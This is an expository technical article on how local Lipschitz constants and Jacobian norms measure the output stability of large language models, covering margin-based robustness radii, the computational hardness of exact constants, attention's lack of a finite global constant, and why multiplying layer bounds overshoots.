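# Local Lipschitz constants and Jacobian norms as measures of output stability in large language models

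## How a Lipschitz constant limits changes in a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Two prompts with the same meaning can lead the same model to different answers, a weakness researchers call prompt sensitivity. The standard mathematical quantity for problems of this kind is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. A model with a low constant is usually considered stable. Nobody can compute the exact constant for a large language model, so researchers report the Frobenius norm of the model's input-output Jacobian (a matrix of slopes, defined below), which is easier to compute. This norm is useful only to the extent that it tracks the Lipschitz constant and the constant tracks changes in the model's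 answers.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording a question changes the answers of 13 models. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions, discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took the majority result across all wordings. These scores were nearly equal because losses on some questions cancelled gains on others. The grade of the original answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority grade for 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% of the sets of wordings contained at least two different grades.

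When a model scores near the ceiling under every prompt, few of its answers can switch between right and wrong from one prompt to another. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered between 98.6 and 98.8% of 1,037 law-school admission questions correctly under three prompt conditions, so at most 2.8% of its answers could switch between any two conditions. But *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the same model's score by 9.3 points when its reasoning was set to minimal. That figure is the drop under the most harmful edit, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

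### A language model as a function

Measuring distances and slopes requires defining the function's input and output. Liu and Chu (2026) define both for the transformer, the design behind current language models, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of *d* numbers that represents the token. A prompt of *n* tokens becomes *n·d* numbers, which form the input *x*. A stack of transformer blocks then turns the vectors into hidden states, one for each token position. A mask prevents each position from using tokens to its right, so only the last position's hidden state carries information about the whole prompt. The output layer maps this hidden state to the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

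Text is discrete, but a language model represents it as embeddings, which are points in a continuous space. The model can compute logits for a point halfway between the embeddings of "big" and "large", even though no typed prompt produces that point. Derivatives, and therefore the Jacobian, require this continuity. The continuity also means that most of the inputs to which a Lipschitz constant applies correspond to no text. A Lipschitz constant can instead be based on a distance between texts, such as the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes Lipschitz constants defined this way.

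A fixed model computes probabilities from embeddings deterministically. Randomness enters afterwards, if the system samples the next token from those probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two runs on the same prompt will pick different tokens 48% of the time, even though the function has not changed. Stability here means how little the model's output changes when its input changes slightly, so it does not include sampling noise. It also does not refer to the smoothness of training, which concerns how the model's weights settle. Faghih and colleagues removed sampling noise by using deterministic decoding, which picks tokens by a fixed rule. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and could not fully separate sampling noise from the effect of changing the prompt, so they treat their figure for prompt-induced variation as an upper bound.

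### The constant, over a whole domain and over a ball

Write *f* for the function and ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs *x* and *y* in the domain. The condition carries the name of Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century professor at Bonn. He first wrote down a version of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount, and later used it to settle when a differential equation has a unique solution.

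The function f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 4x₁ + 5x₂) illustrates the definition. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) shifts the output by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 5. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, −1) shifts the output by (3, −1), for a ratio of 3.16/1.41 = 2.24. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) shifts it by (3, 9), for a ratio of 9.49/1.41 = 6.71, which is the largest ratio for any direction. Because f is linear, the ratios are the same from any starting point, so L = 6.71.

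Most functions are steeper in some places than in others. For example, the output of g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², x₂) moves by 2a + 1 between (a, 0) and (a + 1, 0). This distance grows without limit as *a* grows, so *g* has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole plane, but it does have one on any bounded region. The local Lipschitz constant is defined like the global one, but only over pairs of inputs inside a stated neighbourhood, normally a ball of radius *r* around a given input. For *g* and the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), it is 3. A local constant never exceeds the global one, and it is hard to interpret without its radius. The distinction matters for transformers because standard attention, like *g*, multiplies inputs by inputs and therefore has no finite global constant.

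A Lipschitz constant caps how much the output can change for a perturbation of a given size, so a small constant is read as a sign of stability. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a study of how large models learn "impossible" languages, argues that a smaller constant means a perturbation of fixed size has less influence on the output, and therefore that the model is more stable and performs better. A small constant does guarantee small changes, but a model with a large constant may also change little in practice, because rewording the input may never move it in the steepest direction. According to Brau and colleagues, the most damaging small perturbations to image and audio models take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Better performance does not follow from a smaller constant, for a reason discussed below.

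### The Jacobian and its two norms

Comparing all pairs of inputs is impractical, but derivatives offer an alternative. The input-output Jacobian *J* of a function at an input *x* is the matrix of all its partial derivatives at *x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output *i* changes when only input *j* changes. With logits as the output, a language model's Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every number in the prompt's embeddings. When the input changes by a very small amount δ, the output changes by approximately *J*δ.

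The Jacobian of the linear function *f* above has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) at every input. The Jacobian of *g* has rows (2x₁, 0) and (0, 1), so it depends on x₁. At (1, 0), its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 1).

A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. It maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values. For *f*, these are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *J*ᵀ*J*, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the singular values are about 6.71 and 2.24, the same ratios found earlier for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

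The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value, here 6.71. It is the greatest stretch in any direction.

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(45 + 5), so it combines the stretch in all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch. For *g* at (1, 0), the singular values are 2 and 1, so the spectral norm is 2 and the Frobenius norm is √5 ≈ 2.24.

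### From slopes at points to changes over distances

The Jacobian describes infinitely small steps. A real change has some length, and to bound its effect one adds up the slopes along the way. Let the input move in a straight line from *x* to *y*, and suppose the function is continuously differentiable along that line. Then the total change in the output is the integral of the changes over the small steps:

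f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt

At each point on the line the Jacobian can stretch the step by at most its spectral norm there. Replacing every one of these norms by the largest of them gives the mean value inequality:

‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ (largest ‖J‖₂ on the segment from x to y) · ‖y − x‖

When the input to *g* moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), the output moves from (1, 0) to (2.25, 0), a change of 1.25. The Jacobian's spectral norm grows from 2 to 3 along this path, so the inequality limits the change to at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Using only the norm at the starting point would give 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is less than the actual change.

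The constant follows from this in two halves. If the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, the inequality applies to every pair of inputs, and *L* cannot exceed the supremum (the least upper bound) of ‖J(x)‖₂ over the domain. For the other half, pick any interior point and take a tiny step in the direction that *J* stretches most. The ratio of output distance to input distance comes as close as one likes to ‖J(x)‖₂, and no such ratio may exceed *L*. So the spectral norm at every point is at most *L*, a fact that *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) relies on when it links the two quantities. Together the halves give

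L = sup ‖J(x)‖₂ over all x in the domain.

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses this equation to define the best constant for a differentiable function on all of *n*-dimensional space. The equation also holds on a ball, because a ball is convex, so the local constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm inside the ball. The local constant for *g* is 3 because the largest value of 2x₁ within 0.5 of (1, 0) is 3.

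Some statements of the result leave out the condition that the domain is convex. *Some Fundamental Aspects About Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) quotes a version for vector outputs that allows any domain, while Luo and colleagues include the condition in their version for functions with a single output. Without the condition, the equation can fail. For example, suppose a function is defined only on two intervals, and equals 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 1 on the interval from 2 to 3. Its slope is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 because its output changes by 1 between the inputs 1 and 2. The embeddings of real prompts are also scattered points with gaps between them, so the equation holds for a language model only because the analysis includes all the space between those points.

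Networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), have kinks where no derivative exists. At these points, Luo and colleagues replace the derivative with the Clarke sub-differential, which contains the limits of the nearby slopes and everything between those limits.

### How far an input can move before the top token changes

A bound on how far the logits move does not by itself show whether the token a user sees will change. The choice of the highest logit jumps from one token to another, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that this is true of every classifier that can give more than one answer, and that "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the classifier's scores. To tell whether the chosen token can change, one also needs the margin *m*, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits.

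Let *c* be the top token, *j* any rival, and suppose a perturbation δ of the input changes the vector of logits by Δ. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. The gap between *c* and *j* closes fastest if the logit of *c* falls by some amount *a*, the logit of *j* rises by the same amount, and no other logit moves. Δ then has length √(a² + a²) = √2·a, and the gap has shrunk by 2a, which is √2 times that length. No other way of spending the same length does more damage (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). After the perturbation the gap is therefore at least m − √2·L·‖δ‖, and the top token stays on top as long as

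‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this for image classifiers and used it to certify their robustness. Luo and colleagues give a version for other norms, in which a different factor replaces √2.

With a margin of *m* = 2 and *L* = 10, no perturbation shorter than 2/14.14 = 0.141 can change the top token. This guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.0014 if *L* rises to 1,000, or if *L* stays at 10 and the margin drops to 0.02. *L* alone therefore does not determine whether an answer is stable. For example, doubling every logit doubles both *L* and the margin, so the radius does not change.

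*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's decoding confidence correlated with its stability across prompts. Confidence in this sense is related to the margin, so it should correlate with stability if the slopes are roughly similar from prompt to prompt. But the margin alone does not certify a radius, because without *L* a margin of 2 could go with a radius of any size. A single run of the model gives the margin, while *L* remains unknown after ordinary training.

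Several limits on the guarantee follow from the derivation:

- It runs one way. Below the radius the top token cannot change. Above it the token may or may not change, and the nearest input that flips it could be much farther off.
- If one knows only a local constant, valid within a ball of radius *r*, then δ must be shorter than *r* as well as shorter than m/(√2·L).
- It applies to one next token. For an answer of many tokens under a rule that always takes the top one, the smallest radius along the answer is the one that counts.
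- A certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable. If the model is confidently wrong, it stays wrong throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues note.

The argument does not need to account for softmax, because softmax keeps the logits in the same order. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. If the logits have constant *L*, the output probabilities therefore have a constant of at most *L*/2.

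### Why one point is not a neighbourhood

The Lipschitz bound depends on the largest slope in a region. A Jacobian measured at one prompt gives only the slope at that prompt, and the two can differ by almost any factor. For example, the function tanh(100x) is near −1 for negative inputs and near +1 for positive ones, except in a narrow band around zero, where it rises steeply. Moving from x = 0.1 to x = −0.1 changes the output by about 2. The slope at x = 0.1 is only about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so an estimate based on it would put the change at less than a millionth.

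The mean value inequality is not at fault, since the segment from 0.1 to −0.1 passes through zero, where the slope is 100, and a cap of 100 × 0.2 = 20 comfortably covers a change of 2. What went wrong was the use of the slope at one end in place of the largest slope on the way. The local constant around x = 0.1 depends heavily on the radius:

| Inputs considered | Largest slope of tanh(100x) |
|---|---|
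| x = 0.1 alone | 0.0000008 |
| within 0.05 of 0.1 | 0.018 |
| within 0.09 of 0.1 | 42 |
| within 0.1 of 0.1, or any larger radius | 100 |

This problem is an old one in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that the size of the gradient at an input gives a false sense of security, and that a certificate of robustness needs an upper bound on the gradients all around that input. Liu and Chu bound the change in a token's log probability between two prompts by the gradient at the first prompt times the distance between the prompts' hidden states. Their derivation drops the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion, which is reasonable when the hidden states are close together. When they are far apart, the bound is an approximation that can fail in the way the table shows.

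Khromov and Singh define an effective Lipschitz constant as the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over the region in and around the data, on the grounds that behaviour far from any realistic input matters little. This constant is at most *L*, and the largest norm in a finite sample from the region is a lower bound on it. Measuring at more inputs can improve the bound, but it will be close only if some of them lie near where the function is steepest. For tanh(100x), which is steepest at zero, a sample of inputs that all lie at least 0.1 from zero gives a lower bound below a millionth, however many inputs it contains.

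### A constant of zero, and the two substitutions

The lowest possible Lipschitz constant is zero, and only functions that return the same output for every input have it. A language model of that kind would be perfectly stable under rewording but useless. Khromov and Singh make this point about networks in general, and Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions become the optimal solution in their own training method when the user demands extreme robustness. A smaller constant therefore does not by itself mean better performance.

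A useful model's Lipschitz constant has a lower bound. Suppose two prompts lie a distance *D* apart and require different next tokens, for example because a single "not" reverses a question, and suppose the model predicts each token correctly with margin *m*. The no-flip balls around the two prompts cannot overlap, so *D* must be at least twice their radius, which gives L ≥ √2·m/D. With m = 2 and D = 1, the constant is at least 2.83. If a model confidently distinguishes prompts with nearly identical embeddings, its output must change steeply somewhere between them. Ideally, a model would be less sensitive to changes that preserve meaning and more sensitive to changes that alter it, but a single number for the worst direction cannot separate these two kinds of sensitivity.

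In practice, researchers approximate *L* in two steps. They first replace the supremum over a domain with the spectral norm at particular inputs, such as the prompts in a test set, which is never larger than *L*. They then replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm and, according to *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), takes much less computation. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) describes the Frobenius norm as a common surrogate for the Lipschitz constant and defends it as a practical proxy. Because the first step can lower the estimate and the second can raise it, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on *L*. For the linear function *f*, the first step changes nothing because the slope is the same everywhere, and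 the second raises the value from 6.71 to 7.07. For tanh(100x) at x = 0.1, the first step lowers the value from 100 to 0.0000008, and the second changes nothing because the Jacobian has a single entry.

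## Why the exact constant cannot be computed for a large language model

Researchers measure slopes at individual prompts because they have no way to find the largest slope, the Lipschitz constant, over a whole region of a large model's input space. Computing this constant is hard even for small networks made of the simplest parts. Exact methods also do not apply to a transformer's attention layers, and multiplying the available upper bounds over many layers gives an extremely large number.

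### Choosing which units are on

At any input, a ReLU unit is either on (the number it receives is positive) or off. Take a network with one hidden layer that adds up the outputs of its units,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

where each aᵣ is a vector of weights. Its gradient at *x* is the sum of the vectors aᵣ whose units are on. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the Lipschitz constant of this network is the length of the longest vector one can make by choosing some of the aᵣ and adding them up.

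Suppose there are three units, with a₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (0, 4) and a₃ = (−2, 1). Adding a₁ and a₂ gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding all three gives (1, 5), which has length 5.10. The longest sum is a₂ + a₃ = (−2, 5), which has length 5.39, so the constant is 5.39. The input (−2, 5) turns on exactly those two units.

The choice cannot be made one unit at a time, because whether a vector lengthens the sum depends on which others are present. Adding a₁ lengthens the sum from 4 to 5 when only a₂ is present, but shortens it from 5.39 to 5.10 when a₂ and a₃ are both present. Three units allow 8 combinations, few enough to check by hand, but 100 units allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

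Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with only two layers of weights. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact constant for every such network.

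The proof is a reduction, a fast translation of every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Scaman and Virmaux start from minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. The three-unit example shows how the two problems are related. If sᵣ is 1 when vector r is included in the sum and 0 when it is not, the squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the sᵣ. Maximising it is the same as minimising its negative, which is concave, and the maximum is reached at one of the 2ⁿ corners of the cube.

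### Approximate answers, few inputs and convex networks

An approximate constant would be enough for most purposes, but *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that good approximations also cannot be computed efficiently when input distance is measured by the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes in all inputs, and the ∞-norm takes the largest single change. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which states that no algorithm solves 3SAT in less than exponential time. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses.

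Jordan and Dimakis translate the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, into the problem of computing the Lipschitz constant. If the hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c > 0, where *d* is the size of the network's description. The best possible guarantee would then worsen almost in proportion to the size of the network.

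*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a network has three layers, approximating its Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard for all the usual norms, including the Euclidean norm, which this subject mostly uses.

The same work examines whether the problem becomes manageable when the network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear inside each of them, so one can find the constant by listing the regions, computing one matrix norm in each and keeping the largest. A network with ℓ layers, *n* units per hidden layer and *d* inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For two layers and 1,000 hidden units, this bound is about 10⁶ regions with two inputs and about 10³⁰ with ten.

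For any fixed *d*, this method runs in polynomial time, but *d* is in the exponent. A much better algorithm would run in time g(d) · (size)^c, where *g* is some function and *c* is a constant independent of *d*, so that *d* affected only a multiplying factor. Problems with such an algorithm are called "fixed-parameter tractable". Froese and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which is the standard evidence that no such algorithm exists. Their reduction starts from the clique problem of picking one vertex of each colour so that every two picked vertices share an edge. They also showed that, under the exponential time hypothesis, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.

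Language models have many inputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token by 768 numbers, so even a one-token prompt has 768 inputs. The result is more relevant to the idea that real data occupy only a few dimensions of the input space. Even if they do, and even if those dimensions were known, the exact computation could still be infeasible.

The constant can be hard to compute even for a convex function, although minimising such a function is easy because it has no misleading local minima. The one-layer sum described earlier is convex, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that computing its Euclidean constant is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. This remains true if each hidden unit depends on at most nine inputs, and if only inputs in a ball of radius 1 are considered. Froese and colleagues report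 that two other groups independently reached the same W[1]-hardness result.

The difficulty depends on the norm, however. With the 1-norm, the constant is the largest entry of the gradient, and one can maximise each entry separately by including only the vectors that add to it. In the three-unit example, the constant is 5, the sum of the second entries of a₂ and a₃. Froese and colleagues prove that the 1-norm constant of convex networks is computable in polynomial time.

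The Lipschitz constant can also be approximated to a fixed accuracy for one-layer networks with few inputs. Known methods reach a relative error of ε in time that grows like (1/ε) raised to a multiple of *d*, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the running time by a factor that grows with *d*. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic method can completely separate the effect of *d* on running time from the effect of ε.

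### What exact solvers can handle

These theorems concern the worst case over a family of networks. They rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, but the constant of a particular trained network may still be easy to compute. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode graph problems, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar. Complexity classes describe how running time grows with problem size, so they do not determine how long one particular network takes. Scaman and Virmaux use a simple grid search to find the constants of networks with up to about five inputs. Jordan and Dimakis built an exact solver, LipMIP, which turns the task into an optimisation problem where some variables must be 0 or 1 to record whether a unit is off or on. They note that programs for such problems typically finish much sooner than the worst case.

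The practical question is therefore how large a network the exact solvers can manage. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, describes a solver for any continuous piecewise linear network, meaning one whose input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions with a linear function (plus a constant) on each. It uses a method called branch and bound:

1. For a region of inputs, the solver finds which units might switch on or off inside it and computes an upper bound on the slope there.
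2. It takes the region with the highest upper bound and splits it into smaller ones by fixing the state of one unit.
3. When every unit's state is fixed in a region, the network is linear there and its constant is a single matrix norm, which the solver computes exactly.
4. It discards any region whose upper bound is below an exact value already found elsewhere.

The solver finishes when the highest upper bound equals the best exact value. If a user stops it early, the two numbers still enclose the true constant. Splittgerber ran it on a desktop computer, on networks trained on small tables of data about abalones, wine and bicycle hire:

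| Units per layer, input to output | Activation | Exact constant | Product of layer bounds | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 14.27 | 21 seconds |
| 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 10.41 | 6 minutes |
| 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 5.86 | 37 seconds |
| 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 3.78 | 2 seconds |
| 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 6.10 | 6 minutes |
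| 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 30,848 | 11 hours |
| 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | MaxMin | not found | 13,145 | unfinished after 24 hours |

MaxMin is an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. The computation for the ReLU version of the network with two layers of 24 units had not finished after 12 hours. The network that took 11 hours has 44 hidden units, while the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 in its feed-forward layers alone.

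Restricting the inputs to a small region can make the exact constant faster to compute. For the MaxMin network with two layers of 24 units, the solver took 5 seconds instead of 6 minutes when each input had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, and the constant fell from 4.23 to 3.32. Splittgerber suggests that computing exact local constants could be feasible for fairly complex networks if the region is small enough.

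The exact method for ReLU networks does not extend to transformers, because softmax is not piecewise linear. Inside a region where a ReLU network is linear, its Jacobian is the same at every point, so a solver has to compare only a finite number of matrices. The Jacobian of softmax changes from point to point, so the input space cannot be divided into regions where it is constant. Attention also multiplies inputs by inputs, which is not piecewise linear, and neither are the smooth activation functions common in language models, such as GELU. One could approximate all these functions with many linear pieces, but the solver would then return the exact constant of the approximation rather than that of the original network.

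### Why attention has no finite constant of its own

An attention layer takes a weighted average, for each position, of the vectors at all the positions it can use, then transforms that average with a learned matrix *V*. For position *i*, the weight on position *j* comes from applying softmax to the scores xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where xᵢ is the vector at position *i* and *A* is another learned matrix. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

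Kim and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number, *A* is 1 and *V* is 1. The first output is then a weighted average of x₁, …, x_N with weights proportional to e^(x₁xⱼ). If x₁ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. A small increase in x₁ moves weight towards the larger tokens. The farther apart the tokens are, the faster the weight moves and the more the average changes. At x₁ = 0, the derivative of the first output with respect to x₁ is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, which is unbounded because the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

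For the three tokens 0, *t* and −*t*, the derivative is (2t² + 1)/3, which equals 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. At t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 changes its output from 0 to about 99.3. The derivative grows without limit as *t* increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues prove the same for vectors, for several attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel) and for every p-norm with p at least 1.

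The proof needs tokens of unlimited size, and a transformer does not feed such tokens to its attention layers. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and that this constant depends on the range of the inputs. Current models normalise each vector before it enters an attention layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) describes the two usual forms. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, multiplies it by √d and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean first and then adds a learned offset after the rescaling. In both cases the result lies on an ellipsoid fixed by the learned parameters. With 768 dimensions and all learned factors equal to 1, every vector that enters attention has a length of about √768 = 27.7, however large it was before.

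Normalisation removes the problem of large vectors by dividing by the length, but this magnifies changes to very short ones. If a vector has length 0.001, a sideways change of 0.001 turns its direction by 45 degrees. Without a safeguard, normalisation would have no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. Implementations usually add a small number ε under the square root in the denominator, which caps the slope of RMSNorm at 1/√ε times the largest learned factor. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and factors of 1, the cap is 316. A complete transformer that normalises before every attention and feed-forward layer can therefore have a finite global constant even though attention alone does not, but any bound on that constant includes worst cases such as this 316.

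### Longer prompts and the spread of attention

On bounded inputs, one can ask how the constant of an attention layer depends on the number of tokens *n*. Castin and colleagues prove that if every token vector has length at most *R*, the constant of a masked attention head (the kind that uses only earlier tokens and the current one) is at most

√3 · ‖V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

The bound for unmasked attention has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1. In both cases, the bound grows as the square root of the prompt's length, so quadrupling the length doubles the bound. With both matrix norms equal to 1 and R = 1, the bound for 100 tokens is 24.6. With R = 27.7, it is about 13,400, because the bound grows with the square of the token size R.

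The square root arises when most positions in the prompt attend mainly to one token. If that token's vector moves by a distance δ, about *n* output vectors each move by about δ, so the combined output moves by about √n · δ in Euclidean length. Castin and colleagues show that such inputs exist, so √n growth is unavoidable in the worst case for prompts of realistic length. The Jacobian's spectral norm does not grow with length for every prompt, however. For example, it is 1 at any length if all the token vectors are identical and *V* leaves vectors unchanged.

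To compare real text with the worst case, Castin and colleagues measured the spectral norm of the Jacobian at individual inputs, which they call the local Lipschitz constant, for single attention layers. They used passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the norm grew roughly as the fourth root of the length. At that rate, a prompt 16 times as long would double the norm, whereas the worst-case bound would quadruple. The norm grew as √n for sequences of vectors that the researchers constructed to be difficult, rather than taking them from text.

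With random weights, GPT-2 also showed fourth-root growth, but with its trained weights the norm could grow faster than √n. Castin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the length of a passage and the size of its token vectors after normalisation. This does not contradict their theorem, which holds *R* fixed, but it means that fourth-root growth is not a general law of trained language models. The measurements also stop at 100 tokens, far short of the prompts people now use.

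These bounds depend on the sizes of the weights and tokens and ignore where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include it. Let *P* be the matrix of attention weights, whose row *i* contains the weights pᵢ for position *i*, and let *X* be the matrix of token vectors. They prove that the Jacobian's spectral norm for one attention head is at most

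‖V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2 ‖X‖₂² ‖A‖₂ · max over i of ‖M(pᵢ)‖₂),

where M(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ is the Jacobian of softmax at the point where its output is *p*. The term ‖P‖₂ covers the direct effect of moving the vectors in the average, and the other term covers the change in the weights themselves.

The norm of M(p) is small in two opposite situations. When a position puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights. For two tokens with weights 0.99 and 0.01, the norm is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. When a position spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the norm is 0.001, since each weight is too small to change much. The weights are most sensitive to the scores when a position splits its attention equally between two tokens, where the norm reaches its maximum of 1/2.

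The bound can be large even when M(p) has a small norm, if the tokens are large. In the three-token example above, the first position spreads its attention evenly, so M(p) has a norm of only 1/3. But ‖X‖₂² is 2t², so the bound grows without limit as *t* increases.

For very long inputs, Yudin and colleagues' bound can grow in proportion to *n*, which is worse than √n. But they report that it is tighter than Castin and colleagues' bound in practice, because the attention weights are usually far from the worst case. Their evidence comes from ViT-L, an image model, and ImageNet photographs, so how much tighter the bound would be for language models is uncertain. The bound also applies only at a single input, and attention concentrated on one token there may be evenly split between two tokens at a nearby input.

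### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

Two rules, which Luo and colleagues prove in their survey, combine the bounds for each layer into a bound for the whole model. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants, because each function can multiply a distance by at most its constant. When the outputs of two functions are added, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of their constants.

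A transformer uses both. Each of its layers computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, an arrangement called a residual connection. The unchanged vector has a constant of 1. If the update has a constant of 0.5, the sum has a constant of at most 1.5. Over 64 such layers in a row, the product rule gives

1.5⁶⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹.

The figure 1.5 is optimistic, given the attention bounds above. Even so, the resulting bound is useless as a guarantee. For a margin of 2 between the top two logits, it certifies only that the top token will not change for perturbations shorter than 2/(√2 × 1.9 × 10¹¹), or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹². This is far below the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that language models usually use.

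The model's true constant could be much smaller, because both rules assume that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Consider a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product rule gives 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For 64 layers alternating this way, the product rule gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but the true constant is still 1. The sum rule can also overestimate. If a layer's update is −0.5 times its input, the sum rule again gives 1.5, but the layer halves all distances.

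Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much this misalignment could matter in ordinary ReLU networks. The product rule is exact only if each activation layer carries the direction that one weight matrix stretches most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. If these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, the product rule overshoots by a factor of about π for every activation layer. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the factor is about π⁴, or 97. Because the directions in a trained network are not random, Scaman and Virmaux present this as the most that their own method, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs, could improve on the product rule. In Splittgerber's small networks, the product rule overshot by factors between 1.3 and 3.4. Khromov and Singh have measured such a gap in ResNet50, a much deeper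 image network.

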